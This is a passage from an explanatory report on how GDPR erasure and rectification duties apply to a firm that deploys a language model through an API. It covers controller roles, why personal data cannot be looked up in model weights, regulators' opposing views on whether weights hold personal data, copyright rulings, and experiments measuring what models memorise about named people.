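# Meeting personal data erasure duties when the deployer cannot change model weights

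## Erasure and rectification duties, and what a firm behind an API controls

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people ask an organisation to delete or correct personal data about them. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including a name next to an address or a false rumour about someone. The EU adopted the law in 2016, before anyone was selling chatbots built on large language models. Applying it to these chatbots is awkward, especially for firms that run one without owning the underlying model.

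A surveyor might ask a property website to delete his home address and correct a false claim that his professional body struck him off for fraud in 2019. The site's chatbot for home buyers gave a buyer both the claim and his correct address, and the buyer sent him a screenshot. The website is a deployer, meaning it builds a service on someone else's model. It rents the model from a provider through an API (application programming interface), which lets the site's software send text to the provider's computers and get text back. The website cannot access the model's internals and has never seen the provider's training data.

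### What the surveyor can ask for

The false claim falls under Article 16, the right to rectification, which is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A person can have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, for instance by adding their own statement. Article 5(1)(d) adds a general duty to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data, even if no one asks. While the website checks what happened in 2019, the surveyor can use Article 18 to have the data restricted, so that the site may store them but do little else with them.

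The address falls under Article 17, the right to erasure. Here the surveyor needs a ground, and Article 17(1) has six:

- the firm no longer needs the data for the purposes it collected or used them for;
- the person withdraws consent, and the firm has no other legal basis;
- the person objects under Article 21, and the firm has no overriding legitimate grounds to carry on;
- the firm processed the data unlawfully;
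- EU or national law requires the erasure;
- the firm collected the data while offering an online service to a child.

The surveyor never consented, so he has no consent to withdraw. His most likely grounds for erasure are unlawful processing and objection. Article 21 applies where a firm relies on its "legitimate interests" or on a public task as its legal basis. The person objects on grounds relating to their own situation, and the firm must then stop processing the data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. An objection to direct marketing always succeeds. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French supervisory authority, CNIL, ties erasure from AI models mainly to this right to object. Most such requests therefore depend on whether the firm can show that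 its grounds outweigh the person's interests.

Article 17(3) exempts some processing from the erasure duty. A firm can keep data to the extent it needs them for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, or for legal claims. It can also keep data for archiving, research or statistics that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. If the professional body had in fact struck the surveyor off, a website that warns buyers could plausibly invoke freedom of information to keep that fact, but it would struggle to do so for his home address.

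Under Article 12(3), the firm has one month from receiving a request to tell the person what it has done. It can take two more months if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary, but it must explain the delay within the first month. A request that arrives on 3 March therefore needs an answer by 3 April or, with the extension, by 3 June. A firm that refuses to act has the same month to give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to the supervisory authority (the regulator that enforces the GDPR) or go to court. The firm normally has to do all this for free. It can charge a fee or refuse if it can prove that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

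The firm may be unable to tell which data are the surveyor's. Under Article 11, controllers whose purposes do not require them to identify anyone need not collect or keep extra information just to answer requests. If such a controller can show that it cannot identify the person, it must tell them so where possible, and Articles 15 to 20, which include rectification and erasure, do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Article 11 does not list the right to object, in Article 21, but Article 12(2) separately lets a controller decline requests under Articles 15 to 22 once it has shown that it cannot identify the person.

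For language models, CNIL accepts that a developer will often be able to show that it cannot find a given person inside a model, and suggests that the developer ask the person for prompts that bring the data out. The surveyor has already supplied one in his screenshot. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure and rectification across the AI supply chain, warns that a broad reading of Article 11 could become a loophole for refusing nearly everyone. It also notes that a controller that attacks its own model to find one person's data may expose other people's.

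The wording of these articles could still change, but they apply as they stand until negotiations produce a new law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), a notice of 21 October, announced that member states had agreed a position on simplifying the data protection rules. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position keeps the existing definition of personal data, and the EU institutions will negotiate with each other next.

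### Controller, processor, joint controllers

All the duties above fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The property website is a controller when it decides to offer home buyers a chatbot and chooses what the chatbot is for.

A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf and on its documented instructions. A provider that receives the buyer's question, generates a reply for the website and does nothing else with the text fits that description. Article 28 requires a contract between controller and processor. The contract must require the processor to help the controller answer people's requests, "insofar as this is possible", and to delete or return the data, as the controller chooses, when the service ends.

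Joint controllers decide the purposes and means together. Suppose the website and the provider design a home-buying assistant together and choose the data for its fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on additional data) because both want to sell the result. Article 26 requires them to agree on their respective responsibilities. The surveyor can exercise his rights against either of them regardless of that agreement.

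One firm can have different roles for different operations. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), discussed these roles in its August 2024 consultation paper, *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*. In the paper's example of a closed model offered as a service, the provider is a controller when it collects training data and trains the base model, because it alone makes those decisions. When it runs a customised model for a client, it may be the client's processor or a joint controller, depending on how much real influence the client has.

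The ICO leans towards treating the provider and the client that deploys its model as joint controllers. It reasons that the provider has already settled much of how the deployed model will process data by fixing the training data, the architecture and the safety measures. The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* summarises responses in which technology firms mostly argued that they are processors, because they have too little say over deployment to be controllers there. The ICO kept its position. Five of the seven people and organisations that answered its survey had agreed with it, but that is a small sample, and a consultation outcome is not a ruling. Still, it seems hard to dispute the ICO's points that a contract labelling the provider a processor does not make it one if the facts differ, and that a provider that trains its own models on clients' data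 is a controller for that training, even if the clients benefit too.

This splits the surveyor's request in two. The website has a fair argument that it is not the controller of the training, because it never decided to train a model on his address. But it chose to show the chatbot's answers to home buyers, so it would find it much harder to deny responsibility for them.

### The path of a question

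The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes in unusual detail a chatbot of this kind, My AI. Snapchat's owner, Snap, launched it in February 2023 on top of OpenAI's models. The case was about Snap's risk assessment, not erasure, but the regulator had to establish where the data went.

When a user types a question, Snap's software combines it with some earlier questions, a marker for whether the user's stated age is 13 to 17 and, if the user has allowed it, their city. It adds Snap's guidelines for how the chatbot should respond and sends everything through the API to OpenAI, whose model generates a reply. Snap then checks the reply against a list of terms. If it finds one, the user gets an error message instead. Some kinds of question bring up vetted information and self-help resources.

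Snap collected users' questions and the chatbot's replies, along with IP addresses, user IDs and timestamps. It also kept "Memories", summaries of past conversations that let the chatbot refer to facts about the user. When its software detected commercial intent, Snap passed the question and some user details to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement for the reply.

The ICO concluded that Snap Inc. was the sole controller, but this does not fully settle the dispute over roles. The other candidate was Snap's UK subsidiary, and the reasoning on controllership left out OpenAI. It also dealt with data about Snapchat's users, whereas the surveyor may never have used the chatbot whose output mentions him.

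Many chatbots also have a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents. The system picks passages from it that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt, a technique usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The property website might keep a directory of local surveyors in such an index. The buyer can't tell an address copied from the directory from one that the model produced unaided. CNIL warns about this confusion because the two cases can have different controllers, and whoever added the documents has to deal with requests about them. The website can investigate by asking the same question several times with retrieval switched off. If the address disappears, the directory was probably the source, and the website can fix that itself.

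The table lists the usual components for a deployer with only API access. The entries for the provider's side are typical, but contracts and products vary.

| Component | How the surveyor's data might get there | Who holds it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and earlier conversation | A buyer types his name | Deployer, which sends a copy to the provider | Deployer, before sending |
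| Deployer's instructions | Only if the deployer writes a rule about him | Deployer | Deployer |
| Retrieval index | His entry in the directory | Deployer, or a third party that supplies the documents | Whoever runs the index |
| Training data of the base model | Web pages that mention him | Provider | Provider |
| Weights of the base model | Training on those pages | Provider | Provider |
| Fine-tuned version | Examples that the deployer supplied | Deployer has its examples; provider hosts the weights | Provider, usually at the deployer's request |
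| Provider's filters | A rule that blocks his name | Provider | Provider |
| Deployer's output filter | A rule that blocks his name | Deployer | Deployer |
| Deployer's logs and summaries | Conversations about him | Deployer | Deployer |
| Provider's logs | Copies of the same conversations | Provider | Provider, on the deployer's instructions where it is a processor |

The deployer controls much of this list, and deleting its own copies is mostly ordinary data management. But it cannot change the base model's weights, so it cannot erase any personal data they contain.

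### Why nobody can look up a person in the weights

Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs. A large model has billions of them. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. The training program feeds in a batch of text, has the model predict each next fragment of a word, measures how wrong the predictions were, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made them less wrong. Then it takes the next batch. In its simplest form, this procedure, gradient descent, is one line:

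$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(x_t; w_t)$

Here $w_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $x_t$ for the batch of text, $L$ for the error, $\nabla L$ for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

Suppose training batch 40,000 includes an old web page with the surveyor's address. Training on it changes a vast number of weights, each by a minute amount. The next batch, about cookery and tax law, changes the same weights again. By the end of training, no weight or group of weights belongs to the surveyor as a database row would. CNIL describes each item's contribution to such a model as diffuse and says methods for tracing it are still being researched. It mentions exceptions such as support vector machines, whose parameters can contain training examples outright, but these are an older, simpler kind of model that chatbots don't use.

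The provider could reverse the adjustment made at step 40,000 if it had kept a record of it, but this would not remove the influence of the surveyor's page on later steps. The program calculated every later adjustment from weights that the page had already changed.

None of this stops the model from producing his address. Models can memorise training data, which means they retain information that can later appear in outputs, even though there is no entry to delete. Grasshoff and colleagues cite several studies in which models leaked personal data word for word or nearly so. Regulators disagree about whether memorisation makes the weights themselves personal data.

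The dependable remedy is to remove the surveyor's pages from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Nothing in the new model can derive from pages it never processed, so full retraining is the reference standard for removal. Grasshoff and colleagues report that it is widely considered the approach most compliant with the GDPR. It is also extremely expensive, and Jensen, who shows the procedure step by step in *Data Subject Rights and Machine Learning Models*, slides for a webinar of the EU's cybersecurity agency, comments that it is "not likely to happen for LLMs".

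Machine unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set, using less computation than retraining. Exact methods formally guarantee this result. Approximate methods need much less computation and reduce the data's influence, but they can leave traces, and Grasshoff and colleagues found no standard way to verify the result. Unlearned models also tend to perform worse than retrained ones, and the gap grows as more data are removed. For rectification, the provider has to remove the old fact from the model and then train it on the new one. Jensen writes that further training is "sometimes" ineffective for erasing information and "often" ineffective for correcting it.

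Even full retraining may not fix the surveyor's second complaint, because web pages may never have linked him to fraud. Language models produce probable text, and CNIL points out that an output about a person can come from correlations the model learned from other data. If a buyer asked why the surveyor lost his licence, a model trained on no text about him might still make up a reason. Grasshoff and colleagues insist that a controller has to examine the model itself, because its training data do not show what it failed to memorise or what it will invent.

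The website cannot retrain the base model or make it unlearn data. It lacks the training data and the weights, and it probably could not afford the computing time. Renting does have an advantage, because a model offered only as a service has to be updated only at the provider's site, as Grasshoff and colleagues note, and there are no copies elsewhere to correct. If the provider corrects the model and moves the website to the new version, the surveyor's problem may go away without any change to the website's code. But the provider decides whether and when to do this, and the website's one-month deadline for answering the surveyor has already started.

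## Do model weights contain personal data? Hamburg's answer and California's

The rights to erasure and rectification cover only personal data. If a model's weights contain none, the provider has nothing to erase from them, and the property website can answer the surveyor by dealing with its chatbot's replies and its own records. In July 2024, Hamburg's supervisory authority, one of Germany's regional regulators, took the position that the weights contain no personal data. That September, California enacted a law that appears to take the opposite position.

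### Hamburg's argument

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's ten-page discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, covers only the model itself. The Commissioner accepts that a chatbot built around the model can process personal data.

The argument starts with tokens, the fragments that software cuts all text into before a model processes it, usually shorter than a word and longer than a letter. The Commissioner runs a German sentence, "Ist ein LLM personenbezogen?" (loosely, "Does an LLM store personal data?"), through OpenAI's tokeniser for GPT-3 and gets 12 tokens. The eleventh is "ogen", which the software replaces with the number 6644. Inside the model, each token has an embedding, a long list of numbers such as −0.74, 0.42 and −0.53 that fixes its position relative to other tokens. Training adjusts these positions to reflect which tokens tend to occur together.

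The Commissioner then splits the sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The token "ogen" also ended "personenbezogen". In other contexts, "gel" can be followed by "b" to make "gelb" (yellow), and "Mü" by "he" to make "Mühe" (effort). On this account, the model contains fragments that also occur in unrelated words, plus probabilities for which fragment comes next. It generates the accusation anew each time and has no entry for Mia Müller.

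The Commissioner rejects the comparison some people make between model weights and an encrypted file about Müller, which is still about her even though it is unreadable. The Commissioner's reason is that an encryption key restores the whole original, while nothing restores a model's complete training data.

The legal step concerns the words "relating to" in the GDPR's definition of personal data. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and the coded strings that record people's advertising choices as personal data, at least for some of those who hold them. A library card number can also qualify, if someone can look up the cardholder in the library's database. In the Commissioner's reading, all of these point to a particular person or to something connected with them. The token "ller" does not, and neither does its tendency to follow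 "Mü", which is a pattern in the German language. Because the link to a person is missing, the Commissioner thinks it doesn't matter what means anyone has of identifying someone.

Researchers had already made models reproduce personal data from their training text, but the Commissioner doubts that this proves a model stores personal data in the legal sense. An output may match the training data by coincidence, and an attacker can rule that out only with the training data, which providers rarely publish in full. Designing an attack also takes time and expertise, and defeating a provider's safeguards might be illegal in Germany. These obstacles matter because the Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort.

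This part of the argument fits the surveyor's case badly. The home buyer got a correct address by asking an ordinary question, without attacking anything. A guess is unlikely to get the street and house number right, so if the website has ruled out its own directory, the address most likely came from the weights.

The Danish authority had reached a similar conclusion in October 2023 in guidance for public bodies. It compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data if it contains only aggregated results. Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, quote a further passage in which the Danish authority accepts that attackers can re-identify people from some models. It would treat such re-identification as a data breach, but still not regard the model as personal data. These positions are hard to reconcile, since under the GDPR a breach has to involve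 personal data that someone was processing.

### What Hamburg's view means for a deployer

The Commissioner therefore concludes that storing a language model is not processing of personal data. On this view, people's GDPR rights do not apply to the model, but they do apply to the inputs and outputs of a system that uses it. The Commissioner also concludes that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, but that a violation during training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

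This means the property website can keep using the model even if the provider trained it on the surveyor's pages without a legal basis. Only the provider is responsible for that training. The website still has to choose a provider that protects the model against extraction, and to settle before launch whether the provider is its processor, a joint controller or a separate controller.

The surveyor keeps his rights over the chatbot's replies. In a similar example from the Commissioner, someone types their name into a company's chatbot and gets false information about themselves. That person can demand access, rectification and, where a ground applies, erasure, at least for the input and the output. But the Commissioner does not explain how a firm rectifies an output. The website can correct the reply in its logs, but the model may generate the same claim for another buyer next week. For rectification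 to achieve anything here, the website presumably has to stop the claim from coming back, so the surveyor's request is not much easier to satisfy even though Hamburg's view excludes the weights from it.

### California's wording

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people ask businesses to give them access to their personal information, delete it or correct it. AB 1008 amended the law's definition of personal information. Mahoney (2024) set out the new text in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, a staff memo for the state's privacy regulator. Under it, personal information can exist in physical formats such as paper and vinyl records, digital formats such as text and video files, and abstract digital formats such as encrypted files, metadata and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".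 The governor signed the bill on 28 September 2024, and *California legislative session roundup*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, gives its effective date as 1 January 2025.

This test depends on what a system can output. A chatbot that can output the surveyor's address meets the test however its weights encode the address, so Hamburg's argument about tokens does not apply. Mahoney considered the amendment a restatement of existing law and took it to mean that businesses must answer access, deletion and correction requests for information in their AI systems.

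It is less clear that California has decided anything about weights. Francis and colleagues point out that an earlier draft of the bill referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks", but the final version refers to "systems" without defining them. They also describe a legislative analysis of 31 August 2024 that suggests four ways to comply with a deletion request. A business could filter the system's inputs and outputs, exclude the person's information from the training data, fine-tune the model so that it stops producing the information, or alter the model's parameters directly. A firm with only API access can do the filtering. If filtering is enough, the website could comply in California by doing roughly what Hamburg's view would require.

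Francis and colleagues warn that if the law treats the model itself as containing personal information, suppressing outputs may not count as deletion, particularly because the business has to keep the person's details to filter them. They leave the decision to California's attorney general and privacy agency, through advisories, rules or enforcement, and found no detailed analysis of the point in the agency's July 2024 position. In a letter asking the governor to veto the bill, CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, and its allies complained that the wording was inaccurate and would create confusion where none had existed. Their complaint about the missing definition, at least, seems fair.

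A Californian surveyor's deletion request might fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The CCPA excludes "publicly available information", as the law defines it, from personal information. When AB 1008 passed, the deletion right covered only information that a business had collected from the consumer. An address that a provider copied from a public web page could fall outside the right on either ground, even if the weights contain it.

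### The critics' case

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) argues that a model is itself personal data if someone can extract personal data from it by means reasonably likely to be used. It gives four replies to Hamburg and Denmark. First, the format of information is legally irrelevant, and a JPEG file can be personal data although nobody can recognise a face in its bytes. Second, unlike a statistical report, a model will answer a query about a named person. Third, data can be personal without being accurate, so a model's outputs can be personal data even though they are probabilistic and often wrong. Fourth, personal data must be in the weights because it can be edited there.

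To show this, they had GPT-J 6B, an openly available model, complete the sentence "The last name of the president of the USA is". The output was "Trump". They then used MEMIT, a method for changing particular facts by altering selected weights, to replace that output with "Macron". The edited model completed the sentence with "Macron", and its output for an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same. But when they asked about the president in different words, the output was still "Trump".

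This is decent evidence that weights can encode a link between a description and a name. It also weakens Hamburg's claim that nobody can adjust specific parameters without putting the whole model at risk. But it concerns one fact about one extremely famous person, so it cannot show that a model retained anything about an obscure surveyor. The failed rewording also suggests that a provider would struggle to edit him out of the weights.

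Another problem with Hamburg's token argument is that it would imply that ordinary written files contain no personal data. Every letter in the surveyor's file at his professional body also appears in other texts, but the file still relates to him because of how the letters are arranged. David Rosenthal, a technology lawyer, makes a similar objection in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), an article on the blog of the law firm VISCHER. He points out that a model retains information across many layers, of which embeddings are only a part. GPT-4o gives Donald Trump's date of birth as 14 June 1946 in reply to a plain question, and Rosenthal asks where the date could have come from if not from the model.

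Rosenthal also rejects the view that models contain everything in their training data. GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes and its training text came to about 45 terabytes, so most details cannot have survived. What did survive, he argues, is personal data only for those who can be expected to retrieve it. He treats the prompt as a means of identification, like the key to a vault. If nobody with access to the vault has the key, the contents are not personal data for them. His test has three steps:

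1. Establish who writes the prompts and who sees the outputs.
2. Ask whether those people are reasonably likely to write prompts that bring out personal data not already in the prompt, and whether the readers can identify the person. This takes account of their interest in doing so, since anyone can type anything.
3. Vary the wording and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of tokens. If the answer stays the same, the data are probably in the model. If it keeps changing, the model is probably filling a gap.

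Rosenthal tried the third step on Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner. Asked in German for Schrems's birthday, GPT-4o answered 9 October 1987 at a temperature of 0, 14 October at 0.5 and 3 October at 1. Rosenthal infers that the model contains the month and year but not the day. When he asked about "Maximilian Schrems", he got 11 October with fairly high probability. The model therefore seems to contain the date under Schrems's full name but not under his usual one, which makes a yes or no answer difficult, although a handful of queries is weak evidence.

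Still, the website could easily run this test. If, with retrieval switched off, the model gives the same address for the surveyor through ten rewordings, the address is probably in the weights. If the reason for his supposed expulsion changes from fraud to unpaid fees to drunkenness, the model is probably making it up. The website would still have duties in that case, because Rosenthal accepts that an output can contain personal data even when the model does not. The second step also goes against the website, since people choosing a surveyor are quite likely to ask about one by name. A firm that uses the same model only to summarise its own contracts could more plausibly deny expecting such prompts.

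The standard of proof is also disputed. In Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), Markus Wünschelbaum, an adviser to the Hamburg Commissioner who was speaking for himself, argued that the GDPR does not recognise "probable" personal data, so a regulator cannot fine a firm merely because its model might contain some. Schrems replied that a fine requires more than a probability, but an order to stop, delete or rectify does not. If Schrems is right, Wünschelbaum's argument does little to block the surveyor, who wants a correction rather than a fine.

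The two sides disagree less about remedies than about whether weights are personal data. Nolte and colleagues think the right to erasure can extend to the weights, but they also suggest that some providers may be able to comply by filtering outputs, without removing anything from the model. They disagree with Hamburg more sharply about using a model. If its weights are personal data, storing, sharing or deploying it is processing that needs its own legal basis, and a deployer probably could not treat unlawful training as only the provider's problem.

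Hamburg presented its paper as a snapshot of current knowledge, intended to stimulate debate. Later in 2024, the European Data Protection Board, the EU body responsible for consistent application of the GDPR, said in an opinion that models trained on personal data are not automatically anonymous. This is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's blanket thesis, so a deployer would be unwise to rely on the thesis alone.

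### Whether the same weights can be personal data for one firm only

Rosenthal's test depends on a "relative" approach, under which information can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The Court of Justice considered this approach in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The case began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, and collected their comments. It replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains. It then passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte without first telling the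 people who wrote them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that this breached the SRB's duty to inform them.

A lower EU court partly annulled that finding in 2023 because, as Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* summarises it, Deloitte had no realistic or lawful means of re-identifying anyone. The Court of Justice set the lower court's judgment aside. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) reports that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions, and that the duty to inform had to be assessed from the SRB's viewpoint when it collected the comments. But the Court also accepted that coded data need not be personal data for every recipient, depending on circumstances that include whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. Chiara (2025) describes this as a relative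 approach in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*.

In principle, then, the same weights could be personal data for the provider but not for a customer. The provider has the training data and can run any prompt. If it had a duty to inform the surveyor when it collected his pages, that duty would, by analogy with the SRB, remain even if a customer could not identify him.

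Unlike Deloitte, which had the coded comments but no key, the property website never receives the weights but has what Rosenthal regards as the key, because its users can type the surveyor's name. Once a reply contains his name and address, anyone who reads it can identify him, so the reply is personal data for the website whether or not the weights are.

The ruling should help a customer whose system has no reason to retrieve facts about people, such as a manufacturer that uses the API to sort invoices by product code. Even then, Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation* cautions that a recipient who can ask for the key or otherwise re-identify people may become a joint controller.

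A relative test can also disadvantage the deployer. The provider of a general chatbot might argue that nobody is likely to ask it about an obscure surveyor. Users of a website for home buyers are much more likely to ask about him. On that reasoning, the weights could contain the surveyor's personal data for the website but not for the provider, although only the provider can change them.

### Copyright rulings on whether weights hold copies

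In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart and reached opposite conclusions on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works in its training data.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). The main remaining question was whether importing and distributing the model in the UK was secondary infringement, which depended on whether the model was an "infringing copy" (Adde, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2026). The High Court held that it was not. The weights were the product of learned patterns, and the judge found that they "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman, *Copyright infringement and AI*, 2025).

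The Munich case concerned lyrics by nine German authors. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court was convinced that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form. Hogan Lovells reports that the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics are stored as probability values. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. On 31 July 2026, the same court ruled similarly against Suno, a music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard detail.

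All three judgments have been appealed or could be. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) described that appeal as pending and the Suno judgment as not final. In December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026.

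The two rulings may conflict less than they seem to. In the Munich case, the model reproduced song lyrics almost intact, while the London judge found that a different kind of model had stored no copies, so both courts could be right about the models before them. The Munich court's reasoning on probability values is still a problem for Hamburg's answer, because if a song can survive conversion into probabilities, an address can too.

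But these rulings are only analogies, because copyright protects a particular expression and the GDPR covers information in any wording. A model could disclose the surveyor's address without repeating a sentence from any web page, which would raise no copyright problem but would still disclose personal data. The fraud claim may contain no copied text. Copyright also doesn't depend on who can identify the person described.

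Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that even if Getty wins its appeal, the web-based version of Stable Diffusion would presumably escape liability because its weights stay on servers outside the UK. But keeping weights abroad does not by itself free a provider from the GDPR, which can apply to organisations outside the EU that process data about people inside it.

The Munich court also dismissed GEMA's claim that attributing altered lyrics to the authors violated their personality rights. This is the part of GEMA's case that most resembles the surveyor's complaint about fraud. However, German personality law has its own conditions, so the dismissal does not decide whether someone can have a false output rectified under Article 16.

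## What experiments find about named people in language models

Hamburg and its critics disagree about models in general, but a deployer answering an erasure request needs to know whether a specific model retains anything about a specific person. Researchers have only recently started to measure this.

Earlier work mostly measured how much models leak overall. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes a 2021 study that recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and a 2023 study that found larger models memorise more. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training data word for word, with higher rates for repeated text. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports substantial numbers of home addresses, birthdays and email addresses in C4, a public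 collection of web text that many developers train on. The surveyor wants to know what a model reveals about him, which a leak rate for the whole model doesn't show.

### Scoring one fact about one person

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, built a test for individuals from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. Wikidata records facts as a person, a property and a value, such as "Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris". Staufer kept the 243 properties recorded for at least 100 people, including occupation, spouse, blood type and criminal convictions, and generated more than 5,000 template sentences to express them. The dataset, WikiMem, also has 100 wrong values for each property, taken from other people's entries.

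The test doesn't ask the model any questions. It puts the true value and the wrong ones into the same sentence and calculates from the model's token probabilities how improbable each version is. The measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$\mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$

Here $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $w_t$ after the tokens before it. A lower NLL means the sentence is more probable, and a drop of 3 means it is about 20 times as probable.

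Comparing raw NLLs would be unfair, because "London" is a likelier birthplace than "Ghent" for almost anyone, and because a name can suggest a country. Staufer therefore repeats the calculation with "This person" in place of the name, and with scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe. The score for person $h$ and value $v$ is

$s(h,v) = [\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v) - \mathrm{NLL}(h,v)] - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{avg}[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v) - \mathrm{NLL}(\tilde{h},v)]$

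where $h_0$ is "This person", $\tilde{h}$ is a scrambled name, the average covers all the scrambled names, and $\alpha$ is a weight that Staufer sets to 1.

Suppose Jane Doe comes from Ghent and the test has only three wrong cities. The NLLs in this table are invented.

| City | "This person" | "Jane Doe" | Scrambled names (average) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent (true) | 14.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
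| Lyon | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Porto | 13.5 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Turin | 13.0 | 12.5 | 12.0 | −0.5 |

For Ghent, the first bracket is 14.0 − 9.5 = 4.5 and the second is 14.0 − 12.5 = 1.5, so the score is 3.0. Ghent has the highest score, and the test counts the fact as memorised for this wording.

Staufer also measures how strong the association is. Ghent leads its nearest rival by 2.5. The other cities trail Ghent, so their leads are −2.5, −3.0 and −3.5. The four leads average −1.6, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so Ghent is (2.5 + 1.6) / 2.4 = 1.7 standard deviations above the average.

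When $\alpha$ is 1, the "This person" terms in the formula cancel, and Ghent's score is 12.5 − 9.5. The correction then depends only on the scrambled names, and "Enaj Doe" may not suggest a nationality as strongly as a real name does. Some of the facts that the test counts as memorised could therefore be good guesses from the name.

### Prominence and model size

Staufer tested 15 language models on facts about 200 people from Wikidata. Half the people had a high web presence and half had a low one, judged by the page views, length and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles. The facts were occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship, each worded in 11 ways. The models had between 410 million and 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and anyone can download them.

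The models did substantially better on well-known people. LLaMA 3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, had a memorisation rate of 38.8% for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known people, who are closer to the surveyor's position.

| Model | Memorisation rate | People with no memorised facts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.7% | 7 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.5% | 17 |
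| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 18.3% | 9 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 22.4% | 3 |
| LLaMA 3.1-70B | 18.7% | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.5% | 23 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 6.9% | 46 |

Staufer concludes that memorisation increases with model size. The evidence for these people is mixed, because in three of the four model families the largest model did worse than a smaller one. Strength rose more steadily, from 2.73 in the smallest model to 3.77 in the 70-billion-parameter one. Training data probably matter too. When Staufer gave Mistral-Small hints from the Wikipedia pages of five lesser-known people, it produced only generalities. Staufer suspects that the model's developer had filtered or deduplicated the training text.

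The rates also depend heavily on the counting method. These figures use a strict count, which penalises a fact for every wording that fails. The paper describes this count both as the share of successful wordings and as all or nothing, so the exact meaning of 22.4% is unclear. Under a lenient count, where one successful wording is enough, LLaMA 3.1-8B's rate for well-known people rises above 80% for every property. Staufer suggests that the lenient count may be closer to the legal test of reasonably likely means. That seems right for the surveyor, since a home buyer needs to find only one wording that works. But the lenient count also includes more lucky guesses. A model that ranked 101 values at random would put the true one first in at least one of 11 independent wordings about 10% of the time.

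The study has other limits. Even its lesser-known people have Wikidata entries, which most surveyors don't. The tests were in English, and some of the randomly chosen wrong values were harder to beat than others. The correct value can also rank below a wrong one because it fits the sentence badly, even if the model retains the fact. None of the five facts is as specific as a home address.

### Tests through an API

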